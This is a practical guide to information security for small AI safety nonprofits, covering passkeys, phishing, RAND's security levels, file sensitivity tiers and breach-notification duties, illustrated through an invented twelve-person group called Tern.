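The trial counted clicks by healthcare workers, so its results may not carry over to AI researchers or to stolen passwords. Ten colleagues who discuss a strange email over lunch may learn more than a busy nurse does from a web page. But if the team uses passkeys, not everyone has to spot every fake, because opening a fake login page will usually do no harm.

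People need to know whom to tell when something seems wrong, but an occasional reminder is probably enough for that. Ho and colleagues cite another study in which trained people did no better than people who had only received emails warning them about the consequences of failing again.

Microsoft reports that by the end of June 2026, malicious calls through its Teams chat program had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Attackers on Teams most often pose as the IT help desk. A team of ten can adopt a rule that nobody follows technical instructions from an unexpected caller until they have hung up and contacted the colleague who looks after the computers.

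### Free help

Two sources of free help were clearly available in 2026. One was Project Galileo, which Cloudflare has run since 2014 to protect the websites of independent media, human rights groups and other nonprofits. In June 2026 it covered 3,400 domains in more than 120 countries, according to Cloudflare's *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo*.

Project Galileo mainly helps against floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline, which made up 81.7% of the malicious traffic in Cloudflare (2026). It is useful for a nonprofit's public website, but it won't protect a hiring file in Google Docs. The total in SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare blocked 38.5 billion attacks on civil society groups* (2026) is a poor guide to how many groups had serious trouble, because a single eight-day flood against an Iraqi digital rights group involved 2.6 billion requests.

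British groups can use the National Cyber Security Centre's free guidance and its Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of an attack on their network. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* quotes a recommendation to use both in 2026, along with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections that costs a few hundred pounds. Only 16% of charities in the UK survey had heard of the certificate, and 13% reported having the controls it requires in all five areas. A group that doesn't want the certificate can still use its requirements as a checklist.

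Google's Advanced Protection Program is a stricter setting for the accounts of people at high risk. It requires a passkey or security key, restricts which outside apps can read email and files, and makes account recovery slower. Slower recovery helps keep impostors out but is annoying for someone who has lost all their keys. The program may also block an app people need, so it's worth checking first.

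The digital rights group Access Now has long run a free emergency helpline for activists, journalists and civil society groups. Google and Microsoft have given registered charities free or discounted office software. Funding and eligibility rules change, and some programmes may not count an AI safety group as civil society, so the group should apply or ask before anything goes wrong.

### Why a small group can't stop a determined state

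In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for AI companies that want to protect model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-factor authentication, updates, backups |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, such as one skilled person with several weeks and $10,000 | Qualified security staff always available; outside reviews |
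| 3 | Insiders and criminal gangs, such as ten professionals with several months and $1 million | Constant test attacks; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Four independent layers; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

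The six measures cover much of level 1 and a little of level 2. A team of ten would struggle to do the rest of level 2 by itself, because having security staff available day and night takes four or five people.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas also exist in documents, chats and people's heads, and someone can give them away in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to ideas. Their top level bans remote work, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. Few nonprofits could hire anyone on those terms.

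A nonprofit that keeps its files in ordinary online accounts has no realistic chance of defending them against a determined and capable state. In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect any internet-connected system from such a state. It considered security level 5 impossible at the time, though Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

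Basic measures are still worth taking because most attackers are not determined states. ITPro's *Microsoft issues warning over “opportunistic” cyber criminals targeting big business* reports that at least 52% of cyber incidents were for financial gain and only 4% were purely for espionage. Spies try harder to stay hidden, so their real share may be higher, but a small group probably still has far more to fear from criminals.

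States also use simple methods when those are good enough, as TA419's campaign suggests. Passkeys would have forced the group to try something else, which would have taken more work and perhaps risked revealing a valuable hacking method.

Even the most capable states can give top priority to only a few operations, and a ten-person nonprofit is unlikely to be the target of one. But a state might still break into a low-priority target if it's easy.

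### Where to stop

The objection is correct about secrets that a major state badly wants. No setting makes a shared document safe enough for them, so a small nonprofit should avoid holding them at all.

A team of ten that has taken the six measures doesn't need to buy more security products to protect ordinary drafts and hiring files. RAND advises organisations at level 1 to rely on existing products, because homemade ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. So a small team shouldn't run its own email server or build a secure document store. It can also do without paid phishing simulations.

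A group that holds AI companies' confidential files or runs a service that stores other people's private messages also needs someone whose job includes security. That person needs the authority to take a service offline, even if they can spend only a day a week on security at first.

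## How should a small group handle drafts, hiring files and confidential reports?

Passkeys and updates help keep strangers out of a team's accounts, but the team still has to decide who may open each file. Three levels of sensitivity are enough for most small groups. Open material would be fine if it became public. Private material would embarrass someone or be unfair to them if it leaked. Restricted material would put someone in danger if it leaked, or is covered by a contract that requires the group to protect it.

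| | Open | Private | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Most research drafts, project notes | Applications, interview notes, references, salaries, unused test questions | A whistleblower's report, a complaint, a dangerous finding, an AI company's data |
| Channel | Shared documents, any chat channel | A closed folder; chat without guests, for arrangements only | The company's own system or a separate drive; Signal or a call if someone's safety is at stake |
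| Sharing setting | Link sharing, one document at a time | Named accounts inside the group | Named accounts; no downloads or connected AI tools |
| Readers | Anyone the author invites | The people doing that task | Two to four people on a written list |
| Retention | As long as it is useful | Until a set date, about a year for most hiring files | Until the date in the contract; complaints for as long as someone may need them |

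Most files should be open, since people can only find mistakes in drafts they can read. Authors turn on link sharing for one document at a time, so a misplaced link exposes one draft rather than a whole folder. Deleting old drafts would protect very little.

A small group should share private files with named accounts rather than by open link, because anyone can forward a link, and the group can remove one person's access without affecting the others. Access should depend on the task rather than seniority, so a director who isn't on the hiring panel has no reason to read the references. Chat is a poor place for opinions about candidates because someone who joins a channel later can usually read its history. Setting a deletion date for files and messages limits how much a thief can find.

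A restricted file has few readers because each extra person is another way for it to leak. But it needs at least two, because a sole reader could fall ill and leave everyone locked out, or could quietly bury a complaint. Each restricted folder should also have its own list of readers, so that researchers who study an AI company's data don't see a complaint about a colleague.

A file belongs at the level of its most sensitive sentence. An author who isn't sure of the level can treat the file as private and ask a colleague that day. A file can move to a lower level, for example when a developer has fixed the weakness a report describes. METR uses four classes for company data alone, but a team of twelve would probably forget how that many differ.

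### An invented example

Suppose a nonprofit called Tern tests how AI models behave when they seem to be unsupervised. Ten of its twelve staff work in London and two in California. It has a shared Google Drive, a Slack workspace with nine outside guests, and a hiring round with 140 applicants, of whom 30 live in the EU and nine in California. An AI company has just agreed to send it confidential data in eight weeks.

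The hours in this table are estimates and count everyone's time.

| When | What Tern does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Makes new files visible only to their creator; limits the hiring folder to the panel of three; removes guests nobody can vouch for; adds a second administrator; explains the three levels | 7 |
| First month | Closes old open links; sorts existing folders; reviews every account and guest; sets deletion dates for hiring files; writes a one-page breach plan | 24 |
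| Before the data arrives | Agrees written terms with the company; sets up a separate drive; chooses and briefs the readers; rehearses a breach | 36 |

Tern starts with the hiring folder because the references are already in it, while the company's data is not due for eight weeks. The first day takes seven person-hours, including three for the explanation, which takes each of the twelve people fifteen minutes. The rehearsal takes another twelve person-hours, one per person.

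Tern first asks whether its researchers could read the data on the company's own computers. If not, it needs stricter settings than its size suggests. Google's *Security checklist for small businesses (1-100 users)* says a business with fewer than ten people may have the security needs of a large company, and refers such businesses to the longer checklist for bigger organisations.

The written terms should cover who may read the data, when Tern must delete it, how quickly Tern must report a suspected breach, and what its staff may always tell a regulator. If the separate drive isn't ready in week eight, Tern should ask the company to wait.

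### Documents open to anyone with the link

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. The system behind its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. The files included details of an unreleased model and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blocked access after Fortune alerted it. It blamed human error and said the drafts did not involve customer data or its core systems.

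If a company with a professional security staff can forget to mark files private, so can Tern. With a safer default, a file stays private if someone forgets to change its settings. Google recommends turning link sharing off for new files, so that only the creator can open them until they share them. It also recommends warning people who are about to share a file outside the organisation.

Security Alliance's *Google Workspace Configuration Guide* is stricter. It recommends preventing everyone from making files visible by link, and either blocking outside sharing or limiting it to approved organisations. These settings suit Tern's hiring and restricted drives, but would make it hard to get comments on an ordinary draft from a researcher elsewhere. Tern therefore uses them only on those drives and keeps Google's default on the rest.

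The new default doesn't close links that people have already shared, so Tern sets aside about eight hours for old files. Nobody is likely to guess the address of a Google Doc, but people paste links into chats, calendar entries and forum drafts. A calendar entry such as "second interview" with a candidate's name also reveals that the candidate is looking for a job. Google's checklist recommends showing outsiders only whether someone is free or busy.

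### Former staff and guests who keep access

LessWrong's stolen key and Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's email at OpenAI both caused trouble because nobody had removed them in time.

Suppose Tern's review finds that a former intern can still open 60 documents, including last year's interview notes. Tern closed the intern's work account on their last day, but the intern had shared the documents with a personal address to work from home. The review also finds that two of the nine Slack guests joined for a project that ended in 2024.

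Tern therefore needs to check both who has an account and who can open its important folders. Every guest should have a staff member responsible for them and, where the software allows it, an end date for their access. When somebody leaves, Tern removes their work account, personal addresses, chat access and keys the same day.

*Google Workspace security audit*, by the IT company itGenius, suggests a 15-minute check every quarter and a full one each year or after an important departure. itGenius has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of work, but the schedule seems reasonable. Fifteen minutes is optimistic for a group with nine guests, so Tern allows two hours. According to itGenius, the most common problem in small businesses is an administrator account that is a shared inbox. Google recommends having at least two administrator accounts, each held by a different person and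 used only for tasks that require administrator access.

### Candid hiring notes in wide channels

Tern's panel has been discussing candidates in a Slack channel with eight members, including a guest. Someone wrote there that a candidate is "brilliant but exhausting". The panel moves its notes to the closed folder and keeps a smaller channel for arranging interviews.

Candidates may read what interviewers write about them. In the UK, they can ask for an employer's notes about them, including opinions about whether they suit the job, according to *Shortlisting, testing, and interviewing candidates* from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Moving the notes to a private folder doesn't change this right, although UK law makes an exception for references given in confidence. Interviewers should therefore write down what happened, such as "could not explain the control group in their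 own study", which is also more useful to the rest of the panel.

The safest way to protect some information is not to collect it. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. A gang published samples of the stolen data, which appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported, based on court filings and the hackers' claims, that the stolen data included about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Tern doesn't need to record interviews, and can wait to ask for a passport until it has chosen someone.

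UK data protection law sets no fixed period for keeping applications. The ICO's draft guidance, *Keeping recruitment records*, tells employers not to keep them longer than they need to, which generally means no longer than a candidate has to bring a legal claim. It also warns that employers that delete records too soon may struggle to show that they chose fairly. In one example, a law firm keeps the ten best candidates' details for six months in case of another vacancy, and its application form tells candidates so.

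Tern decides to keep applications for twelve months, subject to a lawyer's advice, and says so in the privacy notice that applicants receive. It can keep anonymous scores for longer to check whether its hiring is fair. In California, employers with five or more staff generally have to keep applications for four years. If this rule covers Tern, it should move the nine Californian applications to an archive that only one or two people can open.

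### Invitations accepted without checking

An impostor could use the AI company's agreement as a pretext, for example by writing to a Tern researcher as the company's "new data manager" and offering to send the first files early. According to Otto, when people replied to TA419, the group that invented an AI policy committee, it sent them a shortened link that passed through several websites before reaching the fake login page. The address in the email therefore didn't show where the link led.

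At the meeting where they settle the terms, Tern and the company each name two contacts and exchange phone numbers. If a later message changes how the data will arrive, Tern calls one of the company's contacts before opening any link or file. For other invitations, staff can answer a friendly first email as usual, but they check with the supposed sender by another route before logging in to anything. The check takes perhaps five minutes, and staff do it far less often than if they checked every stranger who wrote to them.

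### Who does what after a suspected breach

Suppose that on Thursday afternoon of week six, a member of Tern's hiring panel realises she logged in through a fake page that morning. Her account can open all 140 applications.

One named person should be in charge, with a deputy in case that person is away or loses control of their account. They need permission to shut off any account without asking the director, because an intruder can copy a folder while colleagues discuss whether to interrupt someone's work.

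The *Response and Recovery Guide* (2020) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has five steps for small organisations: prepare, identify what is happening, resolve the incident, report it and learn from it. Business in the Community's *Response and Recovery* (2019) lists actions for resolving an incident, such as changing passwords, cleaning infected machines and restoring backups. If a login is stolen, Tern signs the account out everywhere, changes its password, and removes any apps, access keys and email forwarding rules that the owner doesn't recognise. It saves the records of logins and opened files before anyone cleans the laptop, because those records may show what the intruder read.

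Staff discuss all this by phone or on Signal because the intruder may be reading Slack. They also need to find phone numbers without logging in, so Tern prints a copy of the contact list that the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Incident response recovery for smaller businesses* recommends preparing.

Tern tells the AI company that evening. The company's data hasn't arrived, but the intruder may have read emails about it and could now write a convincing message to Tern or the company. Once Tern holds the data, the contract may require it to report incidents within a day or two. The NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident* calls it critical to tell data owners when their data is at risk.

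At noon on Friday, Tern learns from the records that somebody opened the hiring folder from an unfamiliar address. It then has to work out which laws apply.

| | What counts | Telling the authorities | Telling the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Loss, alteration or exposure of any personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
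| EU | The same | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| California | Theft of certain unencrypted data, such as a name with a passport number or medical information, or a login with its password | Within 15 days of telling residents, if more than 500 are affected | Within 30 days of discovery, with some exceptions |

The 72 hours include the weekend, so Tern has until noon on Monday to report to the ICO. It doesn't need all the facts by then. In a similar example in the ICO's *Personal data breaches*, an organisation reports an intrusion before it knows how the attacker got in or whether they copied anything, and sends the details later. Failing to report when required can lead to a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, though a small charity would be very unlikely to pay close to that.

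The applicants are probably at high risk, because some haven't told their employers that they are looking for a job. Tern should write to them directly, explaining what happened, what it might lead to, what Tern is doing about it and whom they can ask. The referees are easy to forget, but they need a message too, because the file contains their names and opinions.

EU law may also apply, because 30 of the applicants are in the EU. A lawyer can advise whether it covers a London group with no EU office, which is much easier to settle before a breach than over a weekend. Organisations with an EU base generally deal with one lead authority, and the ICO advises identifying it in the breach plan. A group without an EU base may have to report separately in each country where affected applicants live.

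California's law covers nonprofits too. Since January 2026 it has required notice within 30 days, although an organisation may take longer if it needs to determine the scope of the breach, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). But the law protects only certain kinds of data. The law firm Constangy's list includes identity numbers, medical information and genetic data, but not a former manager's opinion of someone. If the nine Californians' files contain only CVs and references, this law may not require Tern to notify them. Tern should still tell them on the same day as the others, because the harm to them is the same.

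Mercor's response shows how long a full investigation can take. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March and that Mercor first emailed people in early April. Mercor didn't tell people which of their details the intruder had downloaded until a notice dated 25 June, 87 days after the access ended. It said the review took time because it wanted to be accurate. Sending a short warning first and the details later is sensible, but someone hiding a job search needs to know within days that their application may have leaked. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

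Most mistakes are much smaller. If an interviewer sends notes to the wrong colleague, who points out the error and deletes them, Tern probably does not have to report it. UK law still requires Tern to record the incident, and the record helps show whether the same mistake keeps happening. The ICO also recommends that staff feel able to report near misses. The panel member who admitted her mistake the same day gave Tern most of a weekend to respond. If Tern punishes her, the next person may wait until Monday to admit a mistake.

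### What tighter security costs

The daily delays take more staff time than the setup. If the new rules take each of Tern's twelve staff an extra 20 minutes a week, that is four hours a week, or about 180 hours over a 46-week working year, compared with 67 hours for the three stages of setup. Tern can limit the delays by leaving most drafts open and naming someone who answers access requests the same day. It can also open restricted research after six months unless someone gives a reason to renew the restriction. If staff begin restricting ordinary drafts as a precaution, the person in charge should reopen those drafts.

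Caution about sharing ideas hurts newcomers more than established researchers. In the comments on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, someone a few days into alignment research wanted feedback, fearing that their inexperience would lead them to pursue useless ideas. They offered to write up their work in a Slack channel where a mentor could comment when they had time, but didn't know whom to invite if some of the ideas might be dangerous. The proposal's author suggested getting to know people through training programmes, and wondered about a public list of people willing to answer questions. The author had also dropped a few lines of research because they were hard to discuss safely, so caution can prevent research as well as feedback.

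Tern can't solve this for the whole field, but it can reserve a place on each open draft for a reader none of its staff has worked with. For riskier ideas, it can publish the name of a researcher who will take a first call from a stranger. The caller can describe the type of problem before revealing the idea, and both can then decide whether to continue. Tern can do both of these things without giving newcomers access to its private folders.

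Secrecy can also hide misconduct. A director could mark a complaint "restricted", choose who may read it, and tell everyone else that confidentiality prevents discussion. The person who complained may then feel unable to ask a friend for advice. *How to Stay Healthy and Well* urges people in trouble to resist the instinct to hide from everyone. Nobody has publicly verified its author's account of being threatened, but the advice is sound either way.

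Tern's rules should therefore state what confidentiality doesn't cover. Staff may always talk to a lawyer, a regulator or the police, and UK law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. Complaints about the director go directly to a trustee who isn't on the staff. Twice a year, the same trustee receives a list of the restricted folders and who can open them, with neutral titles and none of the contents. The trustee can ask why a folder is restricted or why only the director can open it.
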